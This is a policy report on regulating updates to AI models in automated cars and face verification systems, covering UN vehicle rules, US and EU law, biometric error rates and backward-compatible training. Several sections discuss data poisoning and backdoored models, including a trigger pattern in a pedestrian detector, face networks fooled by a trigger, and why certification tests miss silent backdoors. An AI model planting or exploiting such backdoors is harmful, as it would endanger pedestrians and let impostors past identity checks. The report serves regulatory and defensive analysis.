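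The UN working group has not settled how far an approved driving system can change before an authority must assess it again. Its list for a second phase of work includes "system updates and thresholds", and draft amendments are due by January 2029. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed explicitly linking in-service findings to corrective action and a review of the approval, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports. The United Kingdom has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 lack a matching assessment provision.

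The supplier's role is also unsettled. The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have considered whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car, which would avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle that uses the system. But a supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear. Both problems could arise if a supplier, rather than the carmaker, retrained the pedestrian detector.

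### The assurance argument after release

The UN rules require a safety case, but makers still have to work out how to argue that a component whose behaviour comes from data is safe. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), offers non-binding guidance, which ISO already plans to revise.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) describes properties that a maker can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". It treats the trained model as a separate element of the vehicle, so a maker cannot dismiss a change to the detector's model by saying that the code has not changed. The specification focuses on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

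After release, the maker is expected to gather evidence from the field and periodically re-evaluate the argument. If the detector were slow to detect wheelchair users at dusk, that would count against the original claim. After retraining the detector, the maker would have to revisit the evidence about the training data as well as the test results. It should check whether the new photographs represent the people and lighting the car will encounter, and whether the detector has become worse at anything it used to do well.

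The specification covers harms from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults. Deliberate tampering is outside that scope, so an argument that covers only these harms could leave the contractor's photographs unexamined. The UN's working group on artificial intelligence makes the connection to security more explicit in its draft catalogue of 23 risks, which includes data poisoning and lists relevant standards for each risk (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The group is turning this work into a reference document for WP.29, listed for June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The document will support future rules but will not impose any.

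### The October argument over model updates

The Netherlands and Japan took different approaches to AI models in cars in papers they submitted to separate UN groups in October 2026 (both summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Each paper shows a difficulty in the other, although the two countries were not debating each other directly.

The Netherlands proposed an AI management system for carmakers, alongside the systems they already run for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover how a carmaker handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors cars on the road. With this system, authorities would not need test procedures for particular AI products, and carmakers would not need re-approval for each model update.

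The best argument for this is that models change faster than authorities can approve them. RDW's *The future of homologation* (2026), from a conference the Dutch authority held in September, notes that vehicles increasingly change after approval. Re-approval can also delay repairs. If an authority had needed two months to approve one of Waymo's urgent fixes, Waymo would have had to keep cars off the road or let them drive with a known fault.

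An audit examines the company's process rather than the model it produces, so a maker can follow every procedure and still release a worse model. The United Kingdom had warned the AI group in April about developers checking their own work, weak control of changes and suppliers, and safety processes that deteriorate over time. An AI management system should prevent these problems, but an auditor who visits occasionally may not notice that it has stopped working.

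Several delegations also oppose automatic mutual recognition of certificates for makers' management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Germany reported problems with assessment and enforcement in a case where one authority certified a maker's management system and another approved the vehicle. The delegations would probably be at least as cautious about a certificate that replaced the re-approval of driving models.

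Japan's paper concerned end-to-end driving systems. Japan acknowledged that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to deploy. But investigators can see little of how the model reached a decision, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and the root cause of an accident can be hard to find. Japan proposed to identify the problems, discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and amend the rules accordingly.

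Japan's concern did not amount to a demand for re-approval after every update, but it weakens the Dutch proposal when it is applied to end-to-end models, because change control depends on knowing what a change has done. With a separate pedestrian detector, the maker can compare the people it detects before and after retraining. In an end-to-end model, training on wheelchair users might also change how the car merges into traffic, and there would be no list of detected objects to help explain why.

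Special rules for end-to-end systems would also have drawbacks. The UN group's terms of reference require its proposals to be "performance based and technology neutral", and failing to detect a pedestrian is just as dangerous when the model is easy to inspect. Rules tied to one design could become outdated quickly. Germany and Japan had suggested another approach in May, with recommended requirements for datasets, test criteria and thresholds that would apply to AI in cars more generally.

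Re-approval would be of limited help with the poisoned detector, because an official test would be no more likely than the maker's own to include the printed pattern. An audit that required records of who supplied each batch of photographs would at least give investigators a place to start. For ordinary faults, re-approval would be more useful than such an audit, since an independent test with stopped school buses might have exposed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release.

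A sensible compromise would let manufacturers ship changes within agreed limits and require a new assessment for anything beyond them, much as medical regulators do with pre-approved changes. The UN group's planned work on thresholds could lead to such a rule. Setting the limits would be the hard part, because a small change to the weights can have a large effect on how the vehicle drives.

### Self-certification in the United States

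American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a vehicle model before sale and acts mainly through investigations and recalls. The maker of the pedestrian detector could therefore send the new weights to its American cars without asking NHTSA first.

If the old model's late detection of wheelchair users amounts to a safety defect, the maker must file a recall even if the retrained detector has already fixed it, as Waymo did with several of its faults. The filing would describe the defect and the remedy, but it need not include a safety case for the new weights. This allows quick repairs, but the public depends on the maker's own checks until something goes wrong.

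NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a docket for public comments on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep it open for a year. The new guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, testing, and monitoring and improvement after deployment. A maker that followed such guidance might prepare much the same evidence as one seeking approval under Regulation 185, but it would not need an authority to accept that evidence before releasing an updated driving model.

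The United States also voted for Global Technical Regulation 26, but that vote does not by itself change American law. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked the public how the draft regulation could relate to future U.S. action on the safety of automated driving systems.

A separate federal rule restricts where driving software can come from. As issued by the US Commerce Department in January 2025, the connected-vehicle rule bars certain automated-driving and communications software with links to China or Russia from passenger cars starting with model year 2027, and restricts communications hardware starting with model year 2030. The rule is meant to keep foreign governments from using suppliers to spy on cars or interfere with them.

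Whether the pedestrian detector complies with this rule depends on who designed or supplied its software, not on how the model behaves. The poisoned detector could comply if an American company had developed it. A detector from a prohibited Chinese supplier could be illegal to sell in a new car even if it were safe.

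## Face verification on phones and at borders

A phone or border database stores numbers that its current face verification model calculated from each enrolled person's face, and a new model usually can't use them. Operators therefore have good reason to keep an old model for years, or to train its successor to produce compatible numbers. Carmakers usually don't have this problem when they replace a driving model, because the car doesn't need anything the old model computed.

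### From camera image to decision

In face verification, also called one-to-one comparison, software checks whether the person at the camera is who they claim to be. A traveller makes that claim by placing a passport on a reader. On a phone, the claim is implicit because the phone normally has one enrolled owner.

The software first finds the face in the camera image and locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates and resizes the picture until the landmarks sit in standard positions, a step called alignment. The aligned picture can be small; *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used squares 112 pixels wide.

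The system then checks that the camera is capturing a live person and not a printed photo, a screen or a mask. This is called presentation attack detection, or liveness detection. Some products run this check earlier, and some use a separate network for it, so one product may contain several models that its maker can update separately. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login, lists separate version numbers for face detection, liveness checking and face matching in its *FIDO Certified Products* entry for Candour-Biometrics.

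A deep network then turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, 128 of them in most of Shen and colleagues' models. Developers train it so that photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people do not. At enrolment the system stores such a list as the person's template. At each later check it computes a fresh list and compares the two, often by cosine similarity:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

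Here $a$ is the fresh list and $b$ is the template. The score $s$ is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The software accepts the person if $s$ reaches a set threshold.

The comparison is a few lines of ordinary code, so a backdoor would more likely be in the network that computes the numbers. When the trigger appeared, the network could turn a stranger's face into a list of numbers close to somebody else's template. The comparison code would then accept the stranger even though it was working correctly.

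### False matches and false non-matches

NIST defines the false match rate as the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below the threshold. FIDO uses the related terms false accept rate and false reject rate, which count whole transactions, each of which can include several attempts.

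Suppose a model's scores for two images of different people follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and its scores for two images of the same person follow one centred on 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The table shows the effect three thresholds would have at an airport that checks 100,000 honest travellers a day.

| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate | Honest travellers rejected per day |
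|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 in 740 | 0.04% | 43 |
| 0.38 | 1 in 13,800 | 0.38% | 383 |
| 0.48 | 1 in 1.26 million | 3.3% | 3,340 |

Raising the threshold from 0.38 to 0.48 makes false matches about 90 times rarer and false rejections almost nine times more common. Only a model that separates the two curves further can reduce both errors at once. Operators usually favour a low false match rate, because a rejected person can try again or show a document to an officer.

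A false match rate measures how often a system wrongly matches impostors who make no special effort to be accepted. Testers compare one volunteer's ordinary face with another volunteer's template, so the rate does not cover people who have prepared an attack, as FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) points out.

### Searching a whole gallery

In one-to-many identification the person makes no claim, and the system compares the face with every template in a gallery. The EU AI Act also distinguishes this from verification. Each extra template is another chance of a false match. If the errors are independent, the chance that a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns a wrong name is

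$$1 - (1 - \mathrm{FMR})^N,$$

where FMR is the false match rate and $N$ the number of templates. At the middle threshold in the table, a search among 300 airline passengers would go wrong about 2% of the time, and a search among 10,000 people about half the time. A model that is good enough to verify passports can therefore be useless for searching a city.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) limit false identifications to 1 search in 1,000 when a provider checks whether a new applicant has already enrolled. The test gallery must be at least 90% as large as the real one, so a provider can't quote a rate measured on a small gallery. A person must review the result before the provider turns anyone away.

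### Face ID

Apple's Face ID camera captures depth and an infrared image. The phone compares these with a stored mathematical representation of the owner's face, as Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* explains. The phone encrypts that representation with a key available only to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of its processor.

The chance that a random person could unlock someone's phone with Face ID is less than 1 in 1 million, according to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*. It rises to as much as 1 in 500,000 if the owner has enrolled two appearances because, as in a larger gallery, a stranger could match any of the enrolled faces. For Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, the chance rises from 1 in 50,000 with one enrolled finger to 1 in 10,000 with five.

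False matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, but Apple gives no figures for these groups and no false non-match rate alongside its published numbers. The phone requires the passcode after five failed attempts. It also requires the passcode before a software update, so fooling the face matcher is not enough to approve new software.

Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) put the chance that a random person could unlock someone else's phone at about 1 in 1,000,000 for the first phone with Face ID. The published figure has stayed almost the same over nine years of new phones and software, so an owner can't tell from it whether the model has changed.

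### Border and airport gates

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) records short-stay visits by non-EU nationals to 29 European countries. It stores a facial image and, for many travellers, fingerprints. The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026) reports more than 160 million entries and exits between October 2025 and August 2026. Border authorities refused entry more than 50,000 times in that period, including to more than 1,500 people whom the European Commission described as serious security risks. These refusals do not measure the face matcher's accuracy, because officers can refuse entry for other reasons, such as a missing visa.

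The total is about half a million crossings a day. If every crossing included a face comparison with the error rates in the table above, the middle threshold would reject about 2,000 honest travellers a day and the strictest about 17,000. A phone owner who fails a face check can enter a passcode instead, but an officer has to deal with each traveller who fails one at a border.

Time at border checkpoints is already scarce. *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that authorities have had to switch the EES off when too many passengers arrived at once, which left some travellers' biometrics uncollected. *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* (Liang, 2026) reports that European airlines and airports proposed six changes in October 2026 to reduce delays, including simpler biometric checks and wider enrolment before travel.

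American airports use both kinds of comparison. At many security checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration compares a live photo with the one on the traveller's identity document. Customs and Border Protection's Traveler Verification Service searches a gallery of photos of the expected passengers. The small gallery keeps false matches rare, and the search doesn't require passengers to present a document. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) examined one-to-many recognition for this kind of airport use. The algorithms it tested are more than five years old, so its results don't show how accurate today's gates are.

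Voice systems and many behavioural systems also compare templates against a threshold. Behavioural systems use traits such as typing rhythm, gait, screen pressure or the angle at which someone holds a phone. NIST counts all of these as biometrics, but its guidelines forbid using voice comparison to log in. Banks and call centres not covered by the guidelines can still use it.

### Why templates keep old models in service

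Two networks trained separately on the same faces will produce lists of numbers that have nothing to do with each other. Training rewards a network for putting photos of one person close together, and it doesn't matter in which direction they point. If one rotated every list that a model produces by the same amount, all the cosine similarities would stay the same:

$$(Ra) \cdot (Rb) = a \cdot b,$$

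where $R$ is the rotation. The rotated model would be exactly as accurate as the original, but comparing its lists with the original's templates would give meaningless scores.

An operator that changes to an unrelated model must therefore replace every template. If it has kept the enrolment photos, it can run them through the new model, which is called backfilling. Shen and colleagues write that large collections contain millions or even billions of images, and that reprocessing them can take a prohibitive amount of time and computing. Without the photos, every person has to enrol again. For the EES, that would mean repeating the slowest part of the process for tens of millions of travellers. The stored facial images, which officers also use, would make it possible to avoid this.

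Face verification models are easier to update at passport gates. The passport chip holds a photograph rather than a template, so the gate computes templates from the photograph and the traveller's face on the spot, and its operator can change the model overnight. Privacy rules can make updates harder elsewhere. NIST allows a system to use the images from a login to adjust a person's template as the face ages, but the system must erase them immediately afterwards. This protects people if someone steals the database, but it also means the system can't use those images to compute templates for a new model.

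The new model also needs a new threshold. A threshold of 0.38 may correspond to 1 false match in 13,800 under one model and 1 in 500 under another. An operator that installed new weights but kept the old threshold could make the system much less secure.

### Backward-compatible training

Shen and colleagues, then at Amazon, looked for a way to replace the model and keep the templates. They trained an old model on half of the people in a set of 1.7 million celebrity photos, and new models on all the people. Their test set, IJB-C, contains about 130,000 photos and video frames of 3,531 people. For each pair of models, they measured how often the system accepted two sets of images of the same person as a match, with the false accept rate held at 1 in 10,000.

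With the obvious solution, a penalty for any difference between the new model's numbers and the old model's, the system accepted only 3.1% of same-person pairs. Shen and colleagues suggest that this constraint is too rigid.

Their own method uses a part of the old model that developers normally discard. During training, a face network has a final layer, the classifier, that names the person in each photo. Backward-compatible training freezes the old model's classifier and trains the new network to work with it as well as with a new classifier. In symbols, training minimises

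$$\ell(f, h; D) + \lambda\, \ell(f, h_0; D'),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $f$ the new network, $h$ its own classifier and $h_0$ the frozen one. $D$ is the new training set, $D'$ is the set of photos used for the compatibility term, and $\lambda$ sets how much that term counts. The new network may have a different architecture from the old one.

| Model for the fresh image | Model for the stored template | Same-person pairs accepted |
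|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 77.9% |
| New, ordinary training | Old | 0.0% |
| New, backward-compatible training | Old | 80.3–80.6% |
| New, backward-compatible training | Same new model | 85.0–85.6% |
| New, ordinary training | Same new model | 87.0% |

These percentages are lower than a border gate would need because many of the IJB-C images are of poor quality. With backward-compatible training, the operator immediately gets a small improvement, up to 30% of what it would gain by recomputing every template with the best new model. In one-to-many search, the improvement was up to 65% of that gain. But even after the operator recomputes all the templates, the compatible model accepts between 1.4 and 2 percentage points fewer same-person pairs than one trained without the compatibility constraint.

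The method failed when Shen and colleagues changed certain details of the new model, such as the form of its training loss. They also tried a chain of three models, each trained to be compatible with the one before. Using templates from the first model, the second model accepted 56.3% of same-person pairs and the third accepted 54.0%. Both did better than the first model, which accepted 41.5%, but the third did worse than the second despite being better trained. An operator that never recomputed its old templates would gradually lose some of the benefit of its updates.

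To address these weaknesses, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, cleaned up noisy old templates before using them to guide the new model, and tested the method on large face datasets. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) argues that such methods still make the new model worse at telling people apart, because they tie it to an inferior predecessor. Its alternative is to recompute templates gradually while the system stays in use.

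*FastFill* (2023) combines the two approaches. It converts old templates with a small learned function, then recomputes them in an order chosen to improve accuracy early. On ImageNet, a general image collection, *FastFill* beat three rival methods by more than 3.5% on the main search measure. It was more than 10% ahead of backward-compatible training before any recomputation.

### Whether compatibility could preserve a backdoor

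No published study appears to have tested whether backward-compatible training carries a backdoor from the old model into the new one. The closest work is on fine-tuning. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) describes backdoors planted in a widely shared "teacher" model that pass into the "student" models other companies build from it. Unlike a student, which keeps most of its teacher's weights, a backward-compatible model can start from fresh ones.

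The new network may not inherit a backdoor from the old one. It is trained so that its output on the training photos works with the old classifier, and in one variant it is also trained to match the old model's output on them. If no photo contains the trigger, the training includes no examples of the planted behaviour. But developers often reuse old training data, and a poisoned collection could plant the backdoor again under any training method. Researchers could test whether the backdoor survives by measuring the attack success rate before and after such an update.

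If a backdoor was active when somebody enrolled, the stored template may be wrong, and an update designed to leave templates alone would keep it. Backfilling, which means recomputing every template from photos, would correct the error if the new model is clean. Accuracy figures don't capture this benefit.

### What testers require after an algorithm changes

Four sets of tests and rules dominate this field. NIST's guidelines, SP 800-63-4, apply to US federal services, and many private providers follow them. NIST also runs open evaluations of face recognition algorithms that developers submit. FIDO certifies the biometric components of login devices and the software that compares selfies with identity documents. ISO/IEC 30107 is the international standard for testing systems against masks, photos and other fakes. FIDO Alliance (2024) sets out the most detailed rules on updates.

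| Scheme | Main measurements | When the algorithm changes |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | False matches at most 1 in 10,000; false non-matches; fakes accepted | Periodic independent tests for identity checks; internal tests recommended on the supplier's update schedule |
| NIST evaluations | Accuracy of each submitted algorithm | The developer can submit the new version for a separate result |
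| FIDO, login components | False accepts, false rejects, fakes accepted | Laboratory retest if a major software change affects matching |
| FIDO, selfie checks | The same three | Impact report after a significant update; FIDO decides whether to require new tests |
| ISO/IEC 30107 | Fakes accepted or detected | Depends on the scheme that uses the standard |

NIST requires independent tests but does not tie them to model updates, so a provider could change models between two tests and rely on its own checks in the meantime. The rules for identity checks also require results for different groups of people. No group's results may be more than 25% worse than the whole population's. For example, if the overall false match rate is 1 in 10,000, no group's rate may exceed 1 in 8,000. A retrained model can improve on average and still break this limit, so repeating only the overall test would not be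 enough.

A new version of a face recognition algorithm can perform quite differently from the last in NIST's open evaluations. In January 2026, an algorithm from Entrust ranked 178th for matching visa photos with border photos, up from 289th for its predecessor, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. An airport relying on such a ranking needs to know which version its supplier has installed.

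For a login component, FIDO lets the laboratory rerun a major software update on biometric data from the original test, provided the vendor has never received that data. This is inexpensive and compares both versions on the same faces, but it adds no new people or conditions. If the sensor changes too, the vendor needs a new certificate. Certificates for selfie checks expire after three years in any case, and FIDO can revoke a certificate if the vendor skips a required retest.

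The number of volunteers limits what such a laboratory can establish. Twenty-five people make 300 pairs. If the system wrongly matches none of them, a rule of thumb gives the laboratory roughly 95% confidence that the false match rate is below about 3 in 300, or 1%. A group of 245 makes 29,890 pairs, enough to support a rate of about 1 in 10,000. These group sizes and limits come from FIDO's summary table for login components, although a later passage in its requirements assigns the limits to different certification levels. To support Apple's figure of 1 in 1 million, a laboratory would need about 2,450 people.

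At the levels with 25 volunteers, the vendor must also declare a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or better from its own tests. The laboratory checks that the vendor has made this declaration but doesn't analyse it in depth. Candour's certificate for selfie checks lists a false accept rate of 0.00% at a level that requires only 25 volunteers. This means the laboratory saw no false accepts, but the true rate could still be slightly above zero.

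Tests with fakes also allow some failures. For selfie checks, FIDO requires testing with 14 types of fake and accepts a product that lets through up to 7% of any one type and 4% overall. NIST also sets a limit of 7%. A new liveness model could let through 6% of one type and still pass, even if its predecessor had let through almost none.

None of the four includes a test for tampering inside the model. They measure how the system responds to ordinary faces and known kinds of fake, so a silent backdoor would not affect the results. A liveness check may not help either, because an impostor wearing an object that acts as a trigger is still a live person, and a correctly working liveness model would pass them.

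NIST's rules on injection attacks, in which someone bypasses the camera and feeds a forged video straight into the software, come closer to security testing. Providers must look for signs of virtual cameras and manipulated images. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has added injection detection to its criteria. A European standard for identity checks, ETSI EN 119 461, already requires such testing, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

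ISO is preparing its own standard for detecting injection attacks, and Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* describes how the people writing it clash over how to evaluate attacks. Biometrics specialists estimate how often an attack succeeds across many attempts, while security specialists ask whether an attacker got in at all. A search for backdoors would need both approaches, but the injection standards cover only the model's inputs, not its weights.

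## Which of these systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to guard against data poisoning and model poisoning. Among the systems in this report, this duty applies mainly to face recognition systems that identify people without their active involvement, such as cameras that scan a station for suspects. It does not apply directly to the driving model in a car, and it does not apply to a phone or passport gate that only checks whether people are who they claim to be.

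Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes whether the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, training data, accuracy and cybersecurity.

### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance, with protections that suit the circumstances and the risks. Providers must also, "where appropriate", take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks and weaknesses specific to AI: data poisoning, model poisoning (the Act's term for tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

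Suppose a firm sells cameras that search a station for people on a police watchlist. It downloaded a face recognition network and fine-tuned it on photographs from a contractor. The clause covers both the network and the photographs. The firm would have to consider who can add photographs, how to check the downloaded network, and what to do if it finds signs of tampering. The clause does not prescribe a test for backdoors or a maximum attack success rate, but according to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

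The words "where appropriate" give the provider some discretion, and the law firm Lewis Silkin finds "some element of proportionality" in the clause. A firm that trained its network from scratch could reasonably do nothing about pre-trained components, since it has none. The camera firm would find that hard to justify. But the provider first decides what is appropriate, and an authority might not examine that decision until something has gone wrong.

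The list does not cover every point of entry. A compromised export tool could add a hidden branch after training without touching the training data or a pre-trained component, although the general duty should still apply. Under the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also consider the underlying computer infrastructure. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" probably covers a contractor who was authorised to supply photographs but not to poison them, though it fits an employee of the provider less well.

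In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2024) interpret the Act as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance and identify shortcomings in its provisions. Good results in ordinary use would not show that a system is resilient against a silent backdoor.

Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access it will give. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the camera firm's downloaded network had such a licence, the firm would have to check the network without a right to help from whoever trained it.

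### What the draft standard adds

A European standard, prEN 18282, should make Article 15(5) more concrete. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued a draft in May 2026. Public comment closed on 14 July, and a formal vote comes later, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The draft standard repeats the Act's list of attacks, including the words "where appropriate". According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German standards body, it adds "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. With such criteria, an assessor could check whether the camera firm screens photographs well enough to detect poisoning, not merely whether it screens them. The standard covers security problems specific to AI, not conventional cybersecurity.

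The standard could also affect who carries out the assessment. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements. Under Article 43, a provider of remote face identification may assess its own system if it has applied such standards in full. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments have designated for this work.

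### When an update needs a new assessment

A model update requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text).

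If the camera firm had planned to retrain its model for poor light, the new version would not need another assessment. Unplanned retraining that made the cameras much less accurate for older people would probably require one. An unplanned feature that detected angry faces would too, because it would change the system's purpose.

Article 43(4) has an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves similar change plans for medical devices.

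The exception does not mention models that makers retrain elsewhere and then install, as is usual for cars and face verification, but a provider can argue that it foresaw the retraining. The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be, and a promise to retrain every three months on new photographs gives little information about what they will contain. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, examined the question in June 2026, when the Commission was still preparing guidelines.

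A poisoned update could easily pass as a planned one. If the plan allowed retraining as long as accuracy stayed above 98%, a model that picked up a silent backdoor from the contractor's photographs would still be within the plan. The backdoor would affect compliance with Article 15 without the provider knowing.

After release, providers must collect and review experience from the system's use so that they can correct problems quickly. This post-market monitoring follows a written plan that is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. Monitoring may miss a backdoor even after someone has used it. If a trigger stopped the cameras from recognising a wanted person, the log would show only that a passer-by did not match the watchlist, which is true of almost all passers-by.

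### Why most of the Act does not reach cars

A driving model can be high-risk under the Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and a third party must assess the product under the relevant law. Type approval involves such an assessment. The current definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure would endanger people, so a pedestrian detector qualifies.

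Annex I lists the product laws to which this classification applies and divides them into two sections. Section B includes the laws on vehicle type-approval and aviation. Article 2(2) exempts Section B products from most of the Act, including Article 15 and the rules on substantial modification and post-market monitoring. A carmaker that retrains a pedestrian detector therefore follows only vehicle law.

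The Act still affects cars indirectly. It amended vehicle law so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the laws in Section B will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", but the regulation sets no deadline for vehicles.

The EU AI Act lets EU countries allow road tests that check whether a driving system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A carmaker could therefore test its system against Article 15 even though that article does not bind the carmaker.

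Annex III, which lists high-risk uses of AI, covers the management of road traffic but not the cars themselves. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this category covers safety components used by a road authority or traffic-system operator that its government has identified as critical. A camera that monitors a driver's face for drowsiness also falls outside Annex III, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

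### Which face recognition systems remain covered

Annex III includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. It explicitly excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The Commission's non-binding draft guidelines, published in May 2026, apply this distinction to many examples.

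| System | Within the high-risk biometric uses? |
|---|---|
| Face unlock on a phone | No |
| Gate that compares a traveller with the passport photograph | No |
| The same gate, if it also searches a criminal database | Yes |
| Entrance camera that searches a list of authorised staff who step up to it | No |
| Ceiling cameras that identify people in a metro station | Yes |
| Call-centre software that infers anger from a customer's voice | Yes, as emotion recognition |

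The staff entrance is a one-to-many search, so the exclusion covers more than the word "verification" suggests. It applies there because people knowingly present themselves to the camera. The draft describes verification itself more narrowly than the Act does. It mentions data stored on a device or document, or in an encrypted database to which only the individual holds the key, whereas the Act's definition does not require the individual to hold the key. A bank that keeps customers' templates and the key on its own servers would meet the Act's definition but not the draft's description, although the draft elsewhere exempts logging in to a bank account.

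Annex III also covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics, such as ethnicity. A separate entry covers AI that border authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, except for checking travel documents. Under the draft, this includes sensors used to find people hidden in vehicles. It could also include searching every stored face to check whether a traveller had registered under another name, even if the traveller cooperated.

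An airport could therefore turn an exempt product into a high-risk one without changing any weights. The draft treats connected AI systems as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so adding a criminal-database search to a passport gate could bring the gate's face matcher under the rules. An airport that made this change itself would become the provider. Under Article 25, the original supplier would have to disclose the product's known limitations and give the airport access for testing, unless the supplier had specified that nobody should convert the product to a high-risk use.

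### The new dates and categories

Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, such as the watchlist cameras, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products listed in Annex I.

Systems already on the market before those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives providers a reason not to update old models. For example, a firm that sold its watchlist cameras in 2027 could avoid the new requirements by keeping a weak model instead of replacing it with a better one. The regulation does not specify whether new weights alone count as a design change. Providers of systems intended for use by public authorities must generally comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

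The regulation moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where the Act applies directly, to Section B. Cars and face verification stayed in their existing categories. The European Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B, but governments did not support such a radical change, according to a negotiating note from the Council of the EU (2026). Medical devices therefore remain in Section A.

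Under another amendment, a product no longer meets the third-party assessment condition for being high-risk if it needs the assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. A phone's face unlock is therefore not high-risk just because the phone needs radio approval.

### Deference to other law, or a gap

The case for leaving cars to vehicle law is strong. Type-approval authorities know how to test vehicles and already oversee cybersecurity and software updates. A second assessment under the AI Act could delay urgent repairs and produce conflicting instructions. The Act also lets the Commission add the missing requirements to vehicle law.

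For now, poisoning is a named threat in the AI Act, which does not bind carmakers. The vehicle rules they must follow cover it only through general duties. Lawmakers could have done more, as they did for machinery. When they moved machinery to Section B, they required the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law, with effect by 2 August 2028, but they set no such deadline for cars.

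The Act's recitals justify excluding face verification by arguing that it probably has little effect on fundamental rights compared with systems that can scan large numbers of people. That argument is reasonable for surveillance but weaker for backdoors, because a trigger that let a stranger pass as someone else at a border would be a serious security failure even though nobody was under surveillance.

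The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, will fill part of this gap. Its main duties apply from December 2027 and will cover phones and commercially sold gate equipment, but not type-approved cars, which the law excludes. Makers will have to assess cybersecurity risks and deal with vulnerabilities, but the essential requirements are general and do not specifically mention poisoned training data.

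For high-risk products such as the watchlist cameras, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can count as compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers those requirements. Authorities should therefore check that the declaration addresses poisoning as well as conventional software flaws.

The gap in the Act's coverage is easier to defend for cars than for face verification, because under vehicle law an approval authority could require evidence about training data once the Commission writes the rule. No comparable approval applies to face verification across the EU. The Commission can add uses to Annex III if they meet the Act's conditions, and face verification at borders would be a sensible first addition.

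## Approving changes to medical and aviation models

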